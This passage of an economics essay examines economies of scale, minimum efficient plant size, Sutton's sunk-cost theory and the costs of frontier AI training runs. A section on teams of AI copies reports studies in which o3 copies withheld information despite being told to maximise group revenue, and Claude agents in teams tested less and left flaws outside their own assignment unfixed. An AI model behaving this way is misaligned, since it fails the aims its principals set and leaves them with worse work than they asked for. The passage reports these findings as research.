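Tjalling Koopmans, another defender of the indivisibility view, wrote in 1957 that he had not found one example of increasing returns that did not involve an indivisible commodity. He thought even a pipeline fit this pattern, because half the length of a pipeline does not carry half the oil. Kaldor, who had once agreed with him, replied that manufacturers can make pipes in a continuous range of widths.

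According to Lipsey, Koopmans confused dividing a finished piece of equipment with building a smaller version of it. Cutting a finished pipeline in half ruins it, but the same is true of almost any machine, including those that are no cheaper per unit in large sizes. A small producer needs to know whether a smaller version can be built. Usually it can, down to the smallest version that does the job. A producer that needs even less capacity has to leave the machine partly idle, and indivisibility explains its higher unit cost. At larger sizes, Lipsey argues, indivisibility can't explain differences in unit cost, which come mainly from how the design of equipment changes with its size.

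Edwards and Starr's analysis supports the older view for labour, since specialisation favours large workforces only when labour is indivisible or has set-up costs. Their claim is broader than Bain's, though, because it includes set-up costs. They also note Kaldor's later point that the cost of equipment may rise with its surface area while its capacity rises with its volume, and they accept that economies of scale in equipment need not come from indivisibility alone.

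If indivisibility fully explains why small producers are at a disadvantage, inventing an efficient small furnace would remove the barrier for everyone who could not afford a large one. But if Chamberlin is right, small producers can remain at a disadvantage even when every machine is available in every size.

The switch from steam engines to electric motors offers some evidence for the indivisibility view. Small steam engines waste heat through their cylinder walls, so a factory would run one large engine and drive all its machines from it by belts. Electric motors work about as well in small sizes as in large ones, and Lipsey gives this as one reason why small manufacturers of parts became efficient after electricity replaced steam. But the factory system survived, as Leijonhufvud's *Capitalism and the Factory System* points out, and the economies of scale in generating electricity were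 even larger. Giving each machine its own motor also let large factories arrange their machines in a more rational order, which Lipsey says helped bring about the assembly line and its large economies of scale.

Whoever develops an efficient small furnace or a small nuclear reactor has to recover the development cost by selling many of them, so a group that wants only one can buy it at a reasonable price only if many other buyers want the same model.

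## Measured costs of being too small and too large

A group that has to copy a strategy at less than its efficient scale needs to know how much the shortfall will cost. Economists began measuring this cost in the mid-twentieth century, mostly for American factories. They also looked for the size at which a firm becomes too big to run well. That size also matters to a small rival, because a larger firm's inefficiency narrows the gap between them.

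### Asking the people who build plants

Engineers can calculate the efficient size of a plant by working out how much fuel, labour and equipment each step of the process needs at different sizes, then adding up the steps at current prices. Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, thought this method promising because it compares plants that all use today's technology. But it gives the cost a plant should have, which may differ from its actual cost, and it covers only processes that engineers have already studied. It is also little help in estimating the costs of a company with several plants, because what the plants gain from one another depends on how the company manages them.

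Joe Bain, who traced all plant economies to indivisible inputs, collected managers' estimates through questionnaires and follow-up interviews with firms in 20 American industries. He published the results in 1956. A manager's estimate includes the breakdowns and quarrels that an engineer's leaves out. It is still an opinion, and probably a poor one about the small sizes that matter most to an imitator, because few managers have run a plant at a quarter of the usual size.

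### Fitting curves to company accounts

Another method uses the recorded costs of many plants to fit a curve relating cost to size. Smith objected that companies divide costs among products by their own rules, which makes the figures hard to compare. He also pointed out that the sample mixes old and new plants, and that the method treats every plant as if it were running at its ideal output.

In a comment published with Smith's survey, Milton Friedman argued that recorded costs contain almost no information about scale. Suppose investors expect a 10% annual return, and two mills each earn $10 million a year before capital costs. One cost $100 million to build, and the other cost $200 million because its owners built it too large. If those owners sell, they will get only $100 million, because the mill's earnings justify no more. After the sale, both mills record capital costs of $10 million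 a year, total costs equal revenue at both, and the oversized mill looks as efficient as the other.

Friedman also described a bias that overstates the cost advantage of size. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 every year but sells 100 units one year and 200 the next. Its cost per unit alternates between $10 and $5 although its size never changes. A survey that included one such firm in its low year and another in its high year would make cost appear to halve as output doubles. Firms with the largest output in a given year are more likely than others to be having a good year, so any ranking by output contains some of this error.

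### Watching which sizes grow

Stigler (1958), in *The Economies of Scale*, proposed the survivor test, which needs no cost data. It sorts an industry's plants or firms into size classes and checks which classes gain a larger share of the industry over time. If competition drives out inefficient producers, the classes that gain share should be the efficient ones.

Brown (2018), in *Establishment Survivorship in U.S. Manufacturing, 1987–1992*, applied the survivor test to nearly all American manufacturing and found a general movement towards smaller plants. In his worked example, the salting and roasting of nuts, factories with 100 to 249 employees raised their share of the industry's value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs) from 9% to 20%. The share of factories with 250 or more employees fell from 66% to 62%, and that of factories with 50 to 99 fell from 17% to 10%. The survivor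 test treats a growing share as a sign of efficiency, but factories with 10 to 24 employees also gained, so it does not single out one efficient size. The overall change in shares is statistically significant, but about half of the test statistic comes from factories with fewer than ten employees, which had only 0.2% of value added in 1987 and 0.7% in 1992. Without them, the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

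A size class can also grow for reasons unrelated to cost. Large firms may use market power, and small ones may rely on cheap family labour or evade the law. Random growth also changes the shares, and *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale and Optimum Firm Size*, a review of the method, distinguishes these changes from those caused by differences in cost. Burns found in *Economies of Scale in Tobacco Manufacture, 1897–1910* that an efficient tobacco factory often needed close to 10% of its market. A single trust dominated the American tobacco industry in those years, until the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, so market power may explain some of the large factories' success.

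For an imitator, the survivor test's main gap is that it does not measure how much more the shrinking size classes pay, and a small holder's share depends heavily on that difference.

Each method has different faults, so agreement between them is some evidence that an estimate is right. They agree fairly well on steel. Peltzman (1977) notes that Bain and Stigler both put the smallest efficient steel firm at about 2% of national output. Rogers, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found survivor results consistent with an earlier engineering estimate of 6 million tons a year for a conventional steel mill.

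### How large an efficient plant was

The managers Bain surveyed put the efficient plant at less than 2.5% of national capacity in most of the 20 industries. Markets are regional for goods that are expensive to ship, so for those industries Bain also calculated the plant's share of the largest regional market. On that basis, the efficient plant supplied less than 2.5% of the market in five industries, 2.5% to 7.5% in nine, and 10% to 25% in six. It supplied more than 25% of the smallest regional markets in six industries.

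| Industry | Period | Method | Efficient size as a share of the market | What 1% of the market would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh meat packing | About 1951 | Managers' estimates | 0.02–0.2% | 5 to 50 efficient plants |
| Flour milling | About 1951 | Managers' estimates | 0.1–0.5% | 2 to 10 efficient plants |
| Steel | 1950s | Managers' estimates and survivor test | About 2% | Half of an efficient firm |
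| Tobacco | 1897–1910 | Survivor test | Often close to 10% | About a tenth of an efficient factory |
| Tractors | About 1951 | Managers' estimates | 10–15% | 7–10% of an efficient plant |
| Typewriters | About 1951 | Managers' estimates | 10–30% | 3–10% of an efficient plant |

Plants between a quarter and a half of the efficient size had significantly higher costs in only about 40% of Bain's industries. Bain concluded in *Economies of Scale* that plant size was very important in two of the 20 industries, moderately important in five and relatively unimportant in nine, while its importance in the other four was unclear. A producer with 1% of the market would therefore have faced a clear handicap in the first seven, where the efficient plant supplied 4% or more of the market and even a plant half that size had noticeably higher costs.

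These penalties look small next to the six-tenths rule. If equipment makes up 30% of a large plant's unit cost, the rule implies that unit costs are about 10% higher at a half-size plant and 22% higher at a quarter-size plant. If equipment makes up only 10%, the penalties are 3% and 7%, which a manager might well call slight. An imitator can learn a good deal about its likely penalty from equipment's share of a rival's costs, before measuring any economies of scale.

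Bain also found that small producers survived in large numbers. Plants and firms of reasonably efficient size typically supplied between 70% and 90% of an American industry's output. The rest came from small plants with appreciably higher costs, usually owned by single-plant firms. This inefficient fringe was larger in most other industrialised countries outside the communist bloc. Factories there needed to be about as big as American ones to be efficient, but they had smaller markets.

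### Firms with many plants

A company with one plant of efficient size may still gain by owning several. Bain had data on this for 12 industries. He found no gain in six and an advantage of 2% to 4% of cost in the other six, partly from central management and partly from cheaper distribution. The leading firms in his industries were often four to twenty times as large as efficiency required, and sometimes larger.

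F. M. Scherer and four co-authors returned to the subject in *The Economics of Multi-Plant Operation* (1975), a study of 12 industries in six countries. One co-author, Alan Beckenstein, complained in *Scale Economies in the Multiplant Firm* (1975) that economists habitually called the advantages of owning several plants vague or absent, although little empirical work existed on any unit larger than the plant. Bain's figures also cover only production and distribution, so they leave out research, the cost that Lipsey's drug company spread over ever more plants.

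By 1990, after another generation of studies, Scherer and David Ross still thought that efficiency was similar over a wide range of firm sizes. *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, quoting a summary of their textbook, reports that they tentatively concluded American manufacturing was considerably more concentrated than economies of scale required. If they were right, many leading firms owed their size to something other than lower costs, and a rival several times smaller could have been as efficient.

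A later study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2022), attributes more to economies of scale. In a century of data on the size of all American corporations, the top 1% of corporations held a persistently rising share of assets and sales. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. It closely followed spending on research and information technology, which are largely fixed costs. Industries that became more concentrated also increased their output faster, which fits economies of scale better than monopoly, since a monopolist usually raises prices by restricting output.

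Canbäck (2004), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations*, reported nearly the opposite, that American markets had on average not become more concentrated and that large firms were not increasingly dominant. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. By Canbäck's figures, large manufacturers employed 16 million people in 1979 and 11 million in 1994, a drop from 16% to 9% of private employment. But large firms can lose workers and still gain sales if they replace labour with software and research. Kwon and colleagues also look at the top 1% of all corporations, a group that gets larger as the number of small companies grows, while older studies usually look at the leading few firms in each industry. A rise in the top 1% measure does not necessarily mean that any single market has fewer efficient competitors.

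### What a giant loses

If unit costs fell up to some size and then stayed level, they would not stop one firm from taking over a whole economy. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one big firm did not carry out all production. P. Sargent Florence had argued in 1933 that no organisation was too large for a single leader to control, and that managers had not yet realised this. E. A. G. Robinson disagreed, arguing that coordination becomes more expensive as a firm grows.

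In 1975 Oliver Williamson gave four reasons why Robinson might be right. People with narrow jobs in a large organisation feel less committed to its purpose. Senior managers escape outside control and pursue their own interests. An employer cannot tie pay to results as closely as a market does. Reports become less accurate as they pass through layers of management, because each person can absorb and pass on only a limited amount.

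The last of these costs can grow slowly. If every manager supervises eight people, a firm of about 600 needs four levels and a firm of about 300,000 needs seven. Suppose each handover between levels preserves 90% of a report. Then 73% of a report from the bottom level reaches the top of the smaller firm, and 53% reaches the top of the larger one, which has 500 times as many people.

Canbäck tested Williamson's account on the 784 largest American manufacturers of 1998, which all had revenue above $500 million. Three of the four problems increased with size and were associated with worse performance, while the result for distorted communication was inconclusive. The problems hurt growth more than profit. Splitting a company into autonomous divisions seemed to help, although Scherer and Ross considered the evidence on that remedy equivocal. Canbäck's sample covers one year and one sector and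 contains no small firms, so it can be used to compare very large companies with large ones, but not to compare either with small ones.

Bureaucracy's effect on growth matters more to shares than a one-off loss of profit would, because differences in growth compound. In the earlier example, the large holder outgrew its small rival by two percentage points a year. If bureaucracy slowed the large holder's growth by that much, the rival would keep its 10% share.

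Direct comparisons of cost also seem to favour medium-sized companies, but they are hard to interpret. Smith reviewed data that the Federal Trade Commission published in 1941, in which the largest company had the lowest costs in only one of 59 comparisons. That proves little, because if size made no difference and each industry had 20 companies, the largest would have the lowest costs only about one time in 20. Grouping the companies by size removes much of this bias, and the medium-sized group still had the lowest costs in ten of 11 cases, although that group included the carmaker Chrysler. Smith also noted that where costs keep falling with size, medium-sized firms either become giants or disappear, so the comparison is possible only in industries where such firms can survive.

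The practical limit on company size has risen. Canbäck wrote that no American business had more than a million employees, and the largest, Wal-Mart, had 910,000 in 1998. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts Amazon's workforce at 1.5 million. Still, no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

Bureaucratic waste in a large firm can cancel a small rival's whole cost disadvantage. When the holder of 10 units needed 20% more resources per unit of output than the holder of 90, its share fell to 8.5%. If the large holder loses a sixth of its resources to bureaucracy, the small holder's share returns to 10%. Canbäck cites an estimate that organisational slack accounts for up to 25% of a large manufacturer's cost of goods sold, so a loss of a sixth is within the range economists have considered. Anything that reduced this waste would hurt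 small rivals even if their own costs stayed the same.

### Workers who share one owner's aims

If Wei Dai is right, companies staffed by loyal copies of one AI would escape most of this waste. The copies would have no reason to hide information from each other, so the company could stop paying for audits, supervision and incentives that work badly. It could also absorb firms in other industries and remove the mark-ups between them. Suppose ore costs $10 a tonne to dig and a monopolist mine sells it for $16. A steelmaker that could get $13 of value from another tonne will not buy it, so a possible gain of $3 is lost. A company that owned both could transfer the ore at $10 and keep the $3. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run everything. This is close to Florence's 1933 position, but it adds a reason why the single leader could finally keep control.

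Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. When he had worked in large companies, his aims had not conflicted with theirs. The difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand, and loyal AI workers would still have to communicate such a plan. Dai replied that the company could run each division as a separate firm, with the chief executive looking only for occasional gains from coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

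Dai's reply shows that a merged company need not do worse than separate ones, but it doesn't show that the merged company would do much better. If unit costs stop falling at a few per cent of the market, as Bain found in most industries, a loyal workforce would let a giant company grow, but its unit costs would be no lower than those of an efficient rival a tenth of its size. The giant would gain a lasting advantage mainly where costs keep falling with size, as with research, or where merging removes mark-ups.

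Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, gave three reasons for doubt when a commenter on *New 80k problem profile* raised Dai's argument. First, specialised AI systems from many sources might outcompete copies of a single system, an idea she took from the researcher Eric Drexler. Second, uniform copies might be less creative and more likely to fail together. Third, Dai's mechanism would concentrate power to an extreme degree only if one actor also had much better AI than everyone else.

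If the errors of any two copies of an AI model have a correlation of 0.2, the average judgement of a thousand copies is only as reliable as that of about five independent judges. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this effect in teams of language models, with a small pilot that estimates how many members add independent evidence and whether adding more will help. A company that runs on copies would still have far more labour than a small rival, but its judgement might not be much better.

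### How teams of copies behave

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether copies of one AI model coordinate when sharing information costs them nothing. Ten copies played a game in which each held some of a hundred pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. They were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have achieved, and copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%. When a program answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could request the right pieces and complete the tasks. When a program made the requests and left the sending to o3, o3 reached 15%. Copies of one model therefore do not automatically share the aims in their instructions, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both passed 90% in the test of sending.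 A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information.

Dai could answer that o3 was not loyal in his sense. *Silo-Bench* (2026) bears on the drawback Shah had in mind, which remains even when nobody's aims conflict. It compares a single agent that has all the data for a problem with teams whose members each hold a part. Teams of two lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of fifty lost between 80% and 100% on the harder problems. One agent could do these tasks alone, so splitting them up only made performance worse, whereas a company divides its work because no single worker can do all of it. None of these experiments compares AI teams with human teams of the same size, which is the comparison Dai's argument needs.

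Structure seems to reduce the drawbacks of using more agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that organised coordination keeps the overhead of adding agents under control, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that errors spread further in teams without central checking.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found another disadvantage of size that does not depend on selfishness. Claude models were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent worked alone or a project manager divided the job among eight coders, all copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model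 in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

Judging from the transcripts, the gap arose because agents in teams tested the finished program less often and, when they saw that it missed patients, were less likely to fix the problem if it lay outside their own assignment. Controlling for testing, discovery and repair reduced the estimated gap across models from 24 points to 4. Srinivasan and colleagues call this behavior diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The evidence for it was weaker in their second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, at 3 points.

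The scores measure which of two conflicting goals a team favoured, so a lower score doesn't mean that the team produced less. Group chats and mutual reviews were unreliable remedies. But without a new kind of AI, the teams came close to the single agent in most cases when the manager wrote a safety specification and gave one coder authority to fix anything in the program. This suggests companies made of copies will still need management, though perhaps far less than human companies do.

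Hadshar's point about a gap in capability depends on how equal the countries are in other ways. She argued that if many countries had similar AI, each could reorganise its economy around one system and none would have a reason to pull ahead. This holds for countries of the same size, but a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller country's resources. Suppose one country has 25 units of resources and another has 2.5, and each must pay a fixed cost of 1 to run its economy this way. They produce 24 and 1.5. Even with identical AI, the smaller country has a tenth of its rival's resources but produces only a sixteenth as much.

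## Minimum sizes that move over time

Bain's estimates describe American industry in about 1951, and a plant that was large enough then may be too small now. A small holder that expects to grow needs to know which way the minimum is moving, and that depends on what sets it. Technology determines the cost of the smallest furnace that stays hot, and that cost does not change when the world gets richer. A racing car, however, has to keep up with the other teams' cars, so the cost of competing rises whenever the leading team spends more.

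John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) builds a theory of industries on the difference between exogenous and endogenous sunk costs. Some industries have only exogenous sunk costs, chiefly the price of one plant of minimum efficient scale. Others also have endogenous sunk costs, such as research or advertising, whose necessary level depends on what rivals choose to spend. In both cases, firms decide whether to enter, then sink their money, then compete for customers. Firms keep entering until the next one could not recover its sunk costs.

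### A market that grows tenfold

Suppose customers spend $1.6 billion in total on a product that any firm can make after sinking $100 million in a plant. Competition lowers prices as firms enter. With N equal firms, the industry's gross profit (sales minus running costs) is 1/N of its sales, so each firm's gross profit is 1/N² of industry sales. Four firms would each earn a gross profit of $100 million and break even. With a fifth, each would earn only $64 million, so the fifth stays out.

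If the market grows tenfold to $16 billion and the plant still costs $100 million, twelve firms can cover that cost. The number of firms only triples because each new firm lowers the others' margins. The entry cost falls from 6.25% of the market to 0.625%, and the share of sales a newcomer needs falls from a quarter to about a twelfth.

Now suppose that buyers choose whatever gives them the most quality for their money, that running costs are the same for every product, and that spending ten times as much on research makes a product 67% better. Twelve firms that spend $100 million each can no longer coexist. If one of them raised its spending to $1 billion, it would collect almost $3 billion, and each of the other eleven would collect $43 million, less than half of what it had sunk. The others would have to raise their own spending or leave the market. The market settles at four firms that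 spend $1 billion each, because then no firm gains by spending more and a fifth firm would lose money at any level of spending.

| Market | Firms, if technology fixes the entry cost at $100 million | Entry cost as a share of the market | Firms, if research buys quality | Outlay per firm | Outlay as a share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion | 4 | 6.25% | 4 | $100 million | 6.25% |
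| $16 billion | 12 | 0.625% | 4 | $1 billion | 6.25% |
| $160 billion | 40 | 0.0625% | 4 | $10 billion | 6.25% |

In the $16 billion market, a newcomer that spends the old $100 million on research sells nothing, because its product is too poor to sell for more than its running costs. It would have to spend $274 million to sell anything. The race has raised the minimum viable size as well as the amount a firm needs to prosper.

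The number four comes from the figures chosen here, but some limit follows from much weaker assumptions. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, gives Sutton's proof. Suppose a firm that spends K times as much as any rival is sure of a gross profit of at least a fraction α of total market sales, and let m be the largest firm's share of sales. No firm in a stable market sinks more than a fraction m of total sales, because it could not earn the money back. A firm that spent K times as much as any rival would therefore pay at most Km and collect at least α, for a net profit of at least α − Km. In a stable market this move cannot earn more than m, the most that any firm's profit could be. So α − Km is at most m, and the largest firm's share is at least α/(1 + K), however large the market becomes.

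In the example, a firm that outspends its rivals tenfold always gets at least 16% of the market, so the theorem implies that the largest firm's share is at least 1.5%. Its actual share is 25%. The theorem rules out a market of a thousand tiny firms, but it allows one much less concentrated than the example.

Sutton's 1998 book applied the same reasoning to research. Vahaly's review of it describes α as a ratio comparing a new entrant's profit with existing firms' current research spending. If a better product would win over only a small group of buyers, α is close to zero and the market can fragment as it grows, but the leaders have to keep spending if it would win over most buyers.

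As Bagwell points out, firms in this model enter before they advertise, so the prospect of a spending race after entry discourages newcomers even though no firm is trying to keep them out. If the market is growing, a newcomer that budgets for what the leaders spend today is therefore budgeting too little.

Tougher price competition also raises the minimum size, even when technology alone sets the entry cost. If competition halved every firm's gross profit, the $16 billion market would hold eight firms instead of twelve. Bagwell cites Symeonidis's finding that concentration rose in the affected manufacturing industries after Britain banned price-fixing agreements. These included industries with heavy advertising, where the theoretical prediction is unclear.

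### Food factories and supermarkets

Sutton tested the theory on 20 narrowly defined food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. He separated industries that sell uniform goods and hardly advertise from those with moderate or heavy advertising. He compared the combined market share of the four largest firms with the size of the market relative to the cost of setting up. Among the uniform goods, the four-firm share fell steeply with market size, and the lowest shares were below 5%. In the other group the lowest share was 25%, although several of those markets were also large.

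The frozen food industry went through the whole cycle in the model. A wave of newcomers fragmented the market, the leading firms responded by advertising more and more, and the industry became concentrated again.

The design has two weaknesses. Firms choose how much to advertise, so which group an industry falls into depends partly on the competition Sutton wanted to explain. The comparison also needs an estimate of the set-up cost in every industry. Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, considers such estimates error-prone and avoids them by studying a single industry in several hundred American metropolitan areas, where the set-up cost is roughly the same and only the size of the market varies.

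Ellickson compared supermarkets, which compete by offering more products in bigger stores, with small grocers, which compete mostly on location. Across 263 areas in 1972, the four largest supermarket firms in each area had on average 70% of supermarket sales, and never less than 34%. The four largest small-grocery firms had on average 26% of small-grocery sales, and as little as 9%. Ellickson used these data to estimate the lowest share the four largest firms could be expected to have in a very large city, which was above 30% for supermarkets and below 10% for small grocers. The estimate for supermarkets was much the same with 1998 data from 317 areas.

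Outlays rose as the theory implies. A typical supermarket stocked 7,800 different items in 1970 and 30,000 in 1990, and the average number of supermarket firms in an area fell from 25 in 1972 to 9 in 1998. New York had unusually low concentration for a large city in the 1998 data, and Ellickson notes that it strictly limits store size. If that is the reason, limiting what leaders may build can keep a market open to smaller firms.

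Small firms did not disappear from the other cities. Ellickson's later paper, *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, redrew the market boundaries to define 51 markets based on where chains had their stores and warehouses. Between four and six firms took most of the sales in each market, whatever its size. Larger markets had more firms in total, but the additional firms formed a fringe of low-quality stores. A small firm can survive in such a fringe, much as Bain's high-cost producers did, but its share of sales will be smaller than its share of stores.

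Other studies have found similar results. Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found that concentration in Chilean retail trades falls as the market grows, except among supermarkets. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with and without escalating outlays and confirmed most of Sutton's predictions.

The escalation depends on quality being a fixed cost. A better newspaper needs more reporters, whose salaries are the same for ten thousand readers as for a million, while a better restaurant needs better ingredients and more staff for every meal. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compared newspapers and restaurants across American cities. Newspapers are better in larger cities, and the market does not fragment. Restaurants in larger cities vary more in quality, and each has a small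 share of the market. A small group can therefore match the best restaurant in town for as many tables as it can afford.

Another objection is that advertising may not really be a sunk cost. Many studies find that its effect on sales fades quickly, so a leader's past campaigns may not protect it for long. Bagwell, following the economist Richard Schmalensee, replies that markets can stay concentrated even when firms advertise and set prices at the same time, as long as fixed spending strongly affects market share.

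The theory also explains little about what happens above its floor. In *Advertising and the Evolution of Market Structure in the US Car Industry*, Geroski and Mazzucato describe a post-war market in which concentration fell while advertising rose sharply. They attribute both changes to the arrival of largely foreign-owned producers. These newcomers are poor models for a small group because many had already grown large in their home markets.

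Sunk costs can even help a small producer once it has entered the market. In *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, Lieberman found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. Firms that had already paid for a plant apparently kept running it when they might otherwise have left.

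### What copying saves

A follower rarely has to pay as much as the first firm did. In *R&D and Innovation*, Mansfield (1984) reports a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981, which used data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products. The cost covered everything from applied research and prototypes to the factory and the start of marketing, including getting around any patent. Imitation cost on average about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

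Patents gave less protection than economists commonly assumed. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. For 23 of the 33 products with patent data, the patent added less than 20% to the cost of copying, although for six products it at least doubled the cost. Industries whose products were cheap to copy tended to be less concentrated.

A saving of a third helps a small holder only a little. In the earlier example with holders of 90 and 10 units, a fixed cost of 5 cut the small holder's share to 5.6%. If the small holder pays only 65% of that cost, its share is 7.4%. The saving is likely to be smaller for projects that consist mainly of plant. If plant and marketing made up half of the original outlay and the copier paid for them in full, it would have to save 70% on research to reach Mansfield's average saving of 35%.

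The time needed to copy a product matters more where development spending is rising. A product that took five years to develop takes about three and a half to copy. If the leaders' spending doubles every two years, it will have more than tripled by the time the copy is ready. The imitator's product will then have cost about a fifth as much as a new leading one.

Even without a formula or a blueprint, a follower learns from a rival's success that the product can be made. For example, a material might have five possible production methods, each costing $100 million to try, with a 50% chance that exactly one works and a 50% chance that none does. A pioneer that tries them one at a time until one works spends $400 million on average and fails half the time, or $800 million per success. A follower who knows only that one of the methods works spends $300 million on average. If a departing employee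 tells the follower which one, the cost falls to $100 million.

New technology often raises the minimum efficient scale of a plant. Mansfield asked 24 firms about the effects of more than 65 major innovations over the previous half-century. Most of the new processes in chemicals and petroleum raised the minimum efficient scale. About half of those in steel did so, and most of the rest had little effect. The share that raised it was higher after 1950 than before, contrary to a well-known hypothesis that large scale was becoming less important. By contrast, fewer than half of the new products made their industries more concentrated.

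When technology sets the minimum size, cheaper equipment lowers it. If the plant in the first model cost $50 million instead of $100 million, the $16 billion market would have room for 17 firms instead of 12. In the second model, halving the price of research does not change the minimum. Each leader still finds it worthwhile to spend $1 billion and gets a better product for the money, much as AI developers have spent more on training while the computation needed for a given ability has fallen. A newcomer benefits only if its costs fall more than the leaders' do, or if it accepts the quality that leaders offered some years ago.

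### Fixed minimums and moving ones

A leader's budget may depend on its lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two rival economies that use artificial general intelligence and ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, technology spread to the follower and the gap closed. In others, the leader reinvested its gains in hardware and learned from wider use, so a modest early lead kept growing. Help for the follower worked best while the gap was still small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and it does not establish which outcome is more likely. If the lead keeps growing, the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, and a minimum size tied to the leader's budget becomes harder for the follower to meet.

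Suppose a group can spend $20 million when the minimum is $100 million, and its budget grows as fast as the market. If technology fixes the minimum, the group can afford it once the market has grown fivefold, though that may be too late for a prize that goes only to the first to succeed. If the minimum doubles each time the market quadruples, the market has to grow 25-fold. If the minimum grows as fast as the market, as it does when more research spending yields better products and the leaders keep their share, the group always has a fifth of what it needs and never reaches the minimum.

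## Frontier AI training runs

AI developers compete to train the most capable model, so the least they must spend depends partly on what their rivals spend. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them, first using huge amounts of text and then through trial and error on tasks (reinforcement learning). A small group that wants its own leading model must pay for the final training run, the experiments to work out how to set it up, and the staff.

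### What one run costs

Suppose the final training run takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose it averages 4 × 10¹⁴. The run then takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. The developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, or 11,000 to finish in 270 days.

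Other reasonable assumptions give different totals. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get between 15% and 35% of a chip's top speed in the first stage of training and pay between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, the same run costs between $120 million and $560 million.

The leaders' own purchases also affect the price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. A rise of that size would increase the rent from $2 to $2.60 per chip-hour and the cost of the run from $140 million to $180 million.

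A medium-sized country could pay any of these sums. Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, so the 90-day run would use about a tenth of it.

### Why a small cluster cannot run for years

A group with 1,000 chips would need eight years for this run, and its model would be obsolete long before the run ended. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year. Together, these gains make a dollar spent on training about four times as effective each year, so a developer that starts a long run gives up the better methods and chips it could have had by waiting.

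This trade-off sets a best length for a run. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and spends the same amount every month of training. A run of T years collects compute in proportion to T, but it uses the methods and chips available at its start, which are worse than those available at its end by a factor of 4.05^T. Effective training is therefore proportional to T/4.05^T, which is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's estimate. Compared with a run of that length, a three-month run ending on the same date gives 67% as much effective training, a one-year run 94%, and a two-year run 46%.

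A group with a tenth of the chips needed for a 90-day run could train for 900 days instead. But if it waited 810 days and trained only for the last 90, with the same monthly budget, it would finish on the same date with 2.2 times as much effective training. Stretching a run from three months to nine cuts the number of chips needed to a third, and stretching it further gains little.

Epoch's 90% interval for the longest sensible run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is this wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. The leaders' runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach the limit around 2027, give or take two years. After that, a follower will gain no advantage by training for nine months, because its rivals will be doing the same.

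### Chips in several places

A group may have enough chips in total but have them spread across sites, such as 11 universities with 1,000 each. Chips that train one model must combine their updates after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes less than a minute, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A link a hundred times faster cuts the exchange to 1.6 seconds. Distance matters much less than link speed, because a signal crosses a thousand kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds.

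Sites with slow links can compress what they send, or train separately for many steps and then average their results. During separate training, their copies of the model drift apart, which wastes some of the training. Epoch mentions spreading runs over more clusters as a way for the leaders to keep growing after 2027, which suggests that the loss is tolerable between well-connected data centres. A coalition of small holders would have to pay for the network and the wasted training, and would still need the same 11,000 chips in total.

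### The experiments before the run

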